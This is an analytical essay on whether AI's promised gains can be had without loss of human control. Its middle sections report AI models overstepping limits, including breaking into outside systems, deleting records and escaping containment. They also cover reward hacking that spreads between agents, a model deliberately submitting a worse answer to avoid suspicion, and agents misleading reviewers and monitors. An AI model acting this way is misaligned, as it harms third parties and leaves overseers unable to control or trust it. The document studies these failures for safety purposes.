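Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the evidence for dangerous properties as weak. It attributed this weakness to immature testing methods and did not conclude that the risk is low.

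### How obedient AI could still leave people powerless

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because institutions can't function without people. An employer has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government needs people who will pay taxes and carry out its orders. AI that does the work more cheaply would remove this dependence.

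Companies produce coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people get that money from work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century. If AI does the work, that money goes to the AI's owners. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its competitors, so even managers who dislike the change have a reason to go along with it. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning skills that machines are about to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

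The early stages could feel like success. Suppose payments for labour start at 60% of national income and grow by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 20 years, workers earn nearly 50% more, but their share of national income has fallen to 13%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich in official statistics.

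States would change for a similar reason. Governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position, and it wouldn't need many soldiers or police officers either. Even dictators currently depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write and interpret laws and explain their options.

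Culture has a weaker version of the same protection. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it usually dies out with them. If AI systems produce, select and spread most ideas, a harmful idea could thrive without benefiting any human community.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their livelihood at a time when it no longer depended on them.

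The argument may overstate how much influence comes from work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with good public services, partly because its institutions were already strong. People could also own shares in AI companies and live on the profits. These are good reasons to think disempowerment isn't automatic. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, Norway still needed its citizens' labour, and shares keep their value only if the state is willing to protect property.

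Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, as depositors do when they hear that a bank may fail, and to organise long before machines have replaced them. Their resistance could reverse the trend or lead to serious conflict.

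Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect economic and military competition to wear it down. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but his objection is less reassuring than it might seem, because people could resist and lose, especially if they began after governments had automated their police and armies. Timing matters a great deal because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Handing over work isn't disempowerment as long as people can take it back, but they could lose the means to do so without noticing at the time.

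### What the promised gains also require

The case for great gains and the case for losing control share some of their assumptions, but not all of them.

| What loss of control requires | Do the largest gains require it too? |
|---|---|
| Agents that plan and act over long periods | Yes for Amodei's "virtual biologist", no for tools such as AlphaFold |
| Work that people can't fully check | Often, though less in mathematics, where computers can check it |
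| Access to computers, laboratories and money | Yes, for research that runs largely without people |
| Goals that nobody intended | No |
| Attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown | No |
| AI that does nearly all human work (for gradual disempowerment) | No for most medical advances, yes for the fastest forecasts of economic growth |

To deliver the promised gains, AI systems would need the abilities and most of the access required for a takeover, but not the unintended goals. Someone who expects AI to compress a century of progress in biology into a decade therefore can't dismiss the risk of a takeover by saying that AI will never be capable enough. They have to argue that developers can give such systems the right goals or restrain those with the wrong ones.

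Gradual disempowerment is harder to separate from the gains, at least the economic ones. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most of the growth comes when machines take over the last few tasks that people still do. Until then, those tasks limit total output, so the people who do them can demand high wages and a say in how things are run. Automating those tasks would increase output the most, but it would also remove the last of that bargaining power, even if every machine worked exactly as its owner intended.

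## What does the behaviour of existing systems show?

During 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI twice stopped some of the training of its strongest models. Neither event was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the systems. But according to the theory, training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and these cases are early evidence of how capable agents behave when that happens.

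### Claude models that attacked real systems

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in security exercises from the same outside partner. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They also didn't say which systems were off limits. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models behaved quite differently:

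- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
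- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered the first three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed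 what it did, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. It found no concealment in these four cases, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. The internal model, which behaved best, had decided to stop, but it went on attacking in most of the reruns when researchers restarted it, so that decision may have been luck.

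In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes it hard to distinguish a reckless model from one that has correctly worked out that nobody will get hurt, and the problem will get worse as models become better at recognising tests.

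Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is worrying because stronger systems will probably write more persuasive reasoning, whether or not they mean to mislead anyone.

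### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped isolation during its own security tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later conceded in a technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to halt any run that its monitors flagged unless staff cleared it within 30 minutes.

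A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said work would resume only after it had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing.

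Asking a chatbot for help does little damage, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones. But a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that the training rewards already penalised this kind of escape. The penalty evidently hadn't removed the behaviour by that stage of training. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

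Frontier training at OpenAI now has no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would have helped in September only if the order had reached the system, so the reliability of the automatic trigger matters more than the system's speed. The company also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for the company to find these weaknesses itself, but this method finds only those that today's models can find.

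OpenAI wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before each large training run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

At the start of September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The announcement *GPT-6 Astra* called the model OpenAI's most aligned. By the end of the month, the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short in alignment tests (Reuters,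 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a commercial product, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It also shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve from one version to the next. But a test can prevent only the failures it measures. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave, because nobody had tried a security exercise that couldn't be solved within its boundaries and that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

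### Models that side with their grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's test results can't show whether it aims for high scores or for what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow what a grader rewards or what their developer's leadership values by changing what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of describing the grader in the instructions because models can recognise such a description as a test. Each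 copy then worked on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
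|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, the models also came to favour the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

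Encouragingly, the table shows that the late version of o3 nearly always kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well, so a grader that rewards honesty can produce honest behaviour. Problems arise when the grader can't tell whether work is good, or when the model believes that nobody is grading. Those conditions will be more common if AI does research that people can't follow.

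Developers add safety training before release, so the experiment doesn't show how released models behave. Højmark and colleagues worry that this training might only teach a model what graders reward in a few more situations, though they haven't shown that it does. They also expect longer reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency, and companies are rapidly increasing how much of it they use.

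### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick it up from one another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code, but one of the tests was faulty and no correct program could pass it. Passing required a trick that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

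| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read, which clearly helped, but a third of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission. When agents working alone were merely told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. That sentence arguably undermined the rule against cheating, so the result is partly due to unclear instructions.

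Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after that to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Some of the results are encouraging. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did so when an honest agent had posted a warning and only 2 after a second warning. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general. Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

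Every task was a programming problem with one broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary use. They show that testing a model alone can badly underestimate how much it cheats in a group, which matters for any plan to run thousands of AI scientists together. Each agent could cheat by copying what appeared to work, without needing a hidden plan. More capable agents might be better at recognising a broken test, but they might also invent better tricks for the others to copy.

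### Failures that AI researchers reduced

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that developers can find and reduce such failures, and that AI can do much of the work. Their AI agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour, and kept improving the ones that scored well.

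For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so using agents could be very useful even if the researchers were equally good.

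The agents also had to help align a model slightly stronger than themselves, which is closer to what developers will need in future. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its score on automated safety audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for so little work, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

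Monitors caught the AI agents doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the cheating affected the final results. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

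People chose the failures and the tests, so the agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has found yet. Some failures may also appear only after days of work, so testing a remedy for them would take days rather than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Whether AI can judge safety research

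Choosing which safety problems to work on is harder to automate because no test gives the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

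In a November rerun, Wang (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, although it is one of the strongest models available. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The general result still suggests that models can become extremely good at mathematics and programming without becoming good judges of safety research.

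The experts were not very reliable either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it rose to 68% for judgements they were strongly confident in, and to 77% when limited to pairs with clearly different scores. The models may therefore be failing to match an uncertain standard. But if experts disagree this much, they can't easily check an AI's judgement.

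*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could fail for this reason even if no AI tried to sabotage it. People and AI systems might overlook the same error, then wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. Chen's agents could use a score to detect their mistakes, but much of the research that would matter for superintelligence has no comparable measure.

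### What people at the laboratories are reported to believe

Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, these models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

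Employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their opinions deserve some weight. But "many" could mean a small minority, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Public statements by company leaders are similar in tone. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

Since the summer's disclosures, OpenAI has given up a planned release and abandoned a training run, and Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the suspicion that the disclosures were meant to make the companies' products sound powerful. That motive is a less convincing explanation of the later actions, because they cost far more than a press release.

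### Early signs or engineering faults

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, treats the summer's incidents as failures of containment, which familiar security practice can prevent. Constellation Research adds that the models wouldn't have attacked anyone without prompting. On this reading, companies told models to break into computers, failed to isolate the models properly, and have now fixed that. Anthropic agrees that the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended.

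This explanation accounts for those four cases but not for all the others. OpenAI's September model was answering a research question, not carrying out an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty barrier can't explain those actions.

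The absence of any goal beyond the task is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 still looked for money, accounts and other people's credentials to finish an exercise. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. But the four incidents show no sign of the more dangerous behaviour in the theory, such as resisting shutdown or keeping power for later use, and two of the models tried to stop.

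Current models sometimes conceal cheating on a task. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to a test's answers. The model submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The eight attempts to mislead Chen's reviewer are further evidence of such concealment. These cases don't show that models conceal long-term plans.

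The incidents were very rare, but this is weak evidence that the models are safe. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one per 69 million transcripts. Nearly all the other transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. When researchers recreated the opportunity, Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80% of the time. The incidents were therefore rare mostly because such opportunities seldom arose, and they will arise more often as companies give agents wider access.

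People noticed and corrected the failures, but often slowly. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. TechSpot also describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June, which the authorities didn't learn about until September. These delays did limited harm because the agents were working on narrow tasks and weren't trying to spread or stay hidden, but a delay of months would be far too long if a system were trying to do either.

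## Can the gains be had without giving up control?

An AI system can escape human control only if it has the ability, a tendency to use it and an opportunity, so removing any one of these should prevent escape. Developers could build specialised systems that lack the ability, or general systems that have no goals. Governments could forbid the most dangerous kind of AI, or halt work on superintelligence until someone shows how to control it. Each of these proposals would mean losing some of the promised gains, and how much is lost depends on which gains need an AI that acts on its own.

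### What AlphaFold did, and what people did

AlphaFold is the best example of how much a narrow system can achieve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a contest called CASP, researchers try to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with a median score of about 92 out of 100, where 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Google DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had measured about 170,000 shapes in the previous fifty years, and at that pace they would have needed almost 60,000 years to measure 200 million.

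People did much of the work before and after AlphaFold made its predictions. They chose the problem, measured the protein shapes that AlphaFold learned from, and ran the contest that showed it worked. They also have to decide what to do with the results. In 2024, a team led by the biologist Andrea Pauli used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. The predictions pointed to a protein called Tmem81, and the team then confirmed in zebrafish and mice that males need the protein to be fertile.

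AlphaFold 2's predictions also have limits. It gives a single still shape, although many proteins move as they work, and it was confident about only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses such models to design drugs. It hoped to start trials in 2025 but later moved the date to the end of 2026, so even very good predictions of shape are only an early step towards a medicine.

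AlphaFold poses almost no risk of a takeover, because it has no model of people or of its own situation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that it used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But AlphaFold had a clear question, answers that were easy to score, and fifty years of measurements, and few problems in biology have all three.

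### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build AI that is general but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape control. Their "Scientist AI" would have high intelligence but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

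Present models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. Bengio thinks they pick up human habits such as self-preservation from the first kind of training, and learn to please from the second. Scientist AI would use much the same text in a different way:

1. Software labels each statement in the training data either as something that somebody said or as an established fact, such as a measurement or a checked proof. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so.
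2. The model learns to give probabilities to the possible facts that would best explain all this. Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that many people saying the Earth is flat wouldn't convince such a model, because group psychology explains their statements better.
3. A user asks whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it. The model returns a probability and can list the statements that support it.
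4. A separate check estimates whether releasing the answer would cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

The same model could also supervise agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the model would estimate the chance of various harms and block the patch if any harm was too likely. Such a guardrail might be useful long before anyone built a full Scientist AI, and Bengio's group plans to start by adapting existing language models. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so it would have to keep up with the strongest agents.

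### Whether it would stay free of goals

A predictor could acquire a goal by accident. If developers rewarded it for accuracy over many years, it might do best by making the world easier to predict. Bengio's design therefore trains the model on a fixed set of data and never adjusts it based on the effects of its answers.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove that this is enough. They show that, under their assumptions,

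probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If predictors were given random settings and grouped by how well they score in training, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many false answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan needs the predictor to label 20 dangerous actions as safe, and random error produces each mistake 10% of the time. The probability of all 20 mistakes is then 10<sup>−20</sup>. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards causing harm.

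The proof depends on those two numbers, and nobody has measured either for a real model. If the training data are misleading about one kind of harm, the predictor could get all 20 answers wrong for the same reason. The theorem also doesn't cover harm that the data give no reason to expect, deliberate misuse, prompts designed to fool the model, or interactions between several predictors. The first step is unfinished too, because the paper specifies what the labelling software has to achieve but doesn't supply a method.

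Critics on the forum LessWrong doubt that the system would stay free of goals. One reader, in a discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, expects a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thinks that persistent errors in its model of the world could work like goals. In response to a related worry, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that hidden goals make a theory longer, while their method favours short theories. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less likely. This is a good argument against an elaborate hidden plan, but a weaker one against a simple plan, because a model that predicts people well already has to represent goals accurately.

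Users could also supply the goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents* argues more generally that anyone who asks an AI for the best plan already has an extremely capable resource, the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The check in step 4 might catch this, but only if it classified the plan as dangerous.

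Bengio now intends to build an agent himself. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose an action based on those estimates. The danger is that a search through many actions will find the ones that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. If the predictor misses one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful actions will find about 100 that pass. To prevent this, Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its predictions are, and reject actions when its confidence is low. This works if those reliability estimates are still accurate in the unusual cases where the predictions are wrong.

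Money may be the more immediate problem. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that Bengio's organisation LawZero has raised about $35 million and would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones. Some critics therefore expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter.

### Why companies build agents anyway

Even a perfectly safe tool won't help its users much if their competitors do better with an agent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to do better in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

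Requiring human approval limits speed. If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each automated trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace, and a rival that trades without approval will win. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess, teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers alone, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes.

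The second reason is that agents should become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to test next. It can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern wrote the essay before GPT-3 existed and has been right about the market. The argument about intelligence is less convincing, partly because Gwern doesn't say how large the advantage is. For predicting protein shapes, it was evidently small because the data already existed. Language models also got much of their general knowledge from predicting fixed text, before anyone trained them to act. Some of the advantage also comes from choosing well rather than from acting, and a tool can recommend the next experiment for a person to run.

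Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can simply decide to build tools. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that training an AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. They mention OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The incidents of 2026 fit this argument, but it applies to general models that developers reward for finishing long tasks and gives little reason to worry about AlphaFold.

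Competition also depends on what the law allows. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects competitive pressure to remain.

### Forbidding the combination

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants the law to change what companies compete to build. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant is autonomous and general but not very intelligent, and a question-answering system like Scientist AI is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre would allow all of these but "close the gates" to systems with all three properties.

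Under Aguirre's plan, developers of such systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could show the developers had been careless, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Liability can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, so Aguirre would also require licences for the most capable systems and set hard limits on computing power. He proposed a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. The second limit is about the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

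The caps would be easier to enforce than they sound, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The chips could also help, for example if their location could be verified. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a coded message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

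But caps on computing power become less effective over time. Aguirre cites evidence that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If that held for general AI, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>25</sup> in five years, the level at which Aguirre would only require companies to file a report. He accepts that the caps might have to be lowered.

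The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that pushing one of them very far tends to raise the others, and ordinary software can turn a passive model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step. The proposal has become harder to carry out since he published it in March 2025. Closing the gates then mostly meant not building new systems, but companies now sell agents that are general, expert in many fields and able to work alone for a day, so a strict version would take existing products away from customers.

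The proposal has one advantage over Scientist AI, in that it also addresses gradual disempowerment. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI gives such good advice that the job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Scientist AI's honest predictions wouldn't prevent this and might speed it up. A rule that keeps people doing the important work would prevent it, at least while the rule lasted.

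Luuk proposes limiting what AI may do and know instead of how intelligent it is. In his simulations of purely digital research, a superhuman researcher was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed authorisation. Approvals can therefore restrain even a very intelligent system, but they also remove most of its speed advantage, so a company racing its competitors would be tempted to drop them.

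### Halting until someone shows it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Aguirre's institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, and tens of thousands of other people. The prohibition would not affect AlphaFold or most of today's AI. The commentary in AI Frontiers calls for stopping earlier, at AGI, until people can definitely keep it under control.

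Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that governments would enforce with military strikes if necessary. In their book they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would take about 4,000 years to perform the 10<sup>27</sup> operations that Aguirre would allow. The same eight chips could probably train a model like AlphaFold within weeks, so even this strict limit would allow some valuable science.

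More efficient training methods would eventually make this limit ineffective too. If the computation needed for training fell 2.5-fold a year, in nine years the eight chips could train a model in one year that would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into more efficient AI, though research is much harder to police than chips. A low limit lasts longer than a high one, but governments would have to inspect many more places to enforce it.

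A halt has a great advantage in that nobody has to know in advance which design is safe, but competition makes it hard to achieve. Aguirre thinks a race to AGI can end in only four ways: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence together. He considers only the first acceptable. But each government can argue that its rival would continue, so neither will stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too.

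Researchers have managed a conditional halt before. In 1974 biologists suspended some kinds of genetic engineering, and the following year they agreed on safety rules and resumed. That halt involved few laboratories and little money. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks at most and applied only to OpenAI.

The condition for ending a halt could also be hard to meet, since experts disagree about what would count as safe and may need powerful systems to find out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to study whether safe superintelligence is possible, which would be much better than asking an agent that might have an interest in the answer. During a halt, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Aguirre calls this "a real cost", and Bostrom has tried to calculate what length of pause would be worthwhile.

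### What kind of AI each gain needs

Predicting protein structures required only a narrow AI system, and so, mostly, does designing drugs. Specialised software helped produce rentosertib and zasocitinib, while people chose what to do with the molecules. Choosing the right target for a drug is harder because it requires knowledge from across biology, so a general predictor would suit this task well. A company could ask how likely blocking a certain protein is to help patients, and a well-calibrated answer would help it avoid some hopeless trials. Letting the AI act by itself would add little, because the trials take years either way.

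Proofs seem to need a general system that works alone for long periods. Claude spent eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem, which would have been impossible if a person had to approve every step. But a system that writes proofs needs no money, laboratory or internet access, and a proof checker can reject anything invalid. Developers can therefore allow it a lot of intelligence and autonomy while removing nearly all its opportunity to do harm. They still have to isolate it properly, which OpenAI failed to do in September with a model that was only meant to answer a research question.

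Running a laboratory comes closest to requiring a full agent, since somebody has to choose experiments, order materials and respond when things go wrong. Even here, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose dividing the work. The AI would keep a list of competing theories and suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between them, and people would run the experiment and give it the result.

Keeping people in charge slows research more when the experiments are short. If a person needs a day to approve each experiment, a week-long cell experiment takes 14% longer, but a one-minute software test takes more than 1,400 times as long. Biologists could therefore keep control without slowing down much, as long as they could understand the proposals and keep up with them. The same control would slow AI companies' automated AI research far more, and losing control would probably matter most there.

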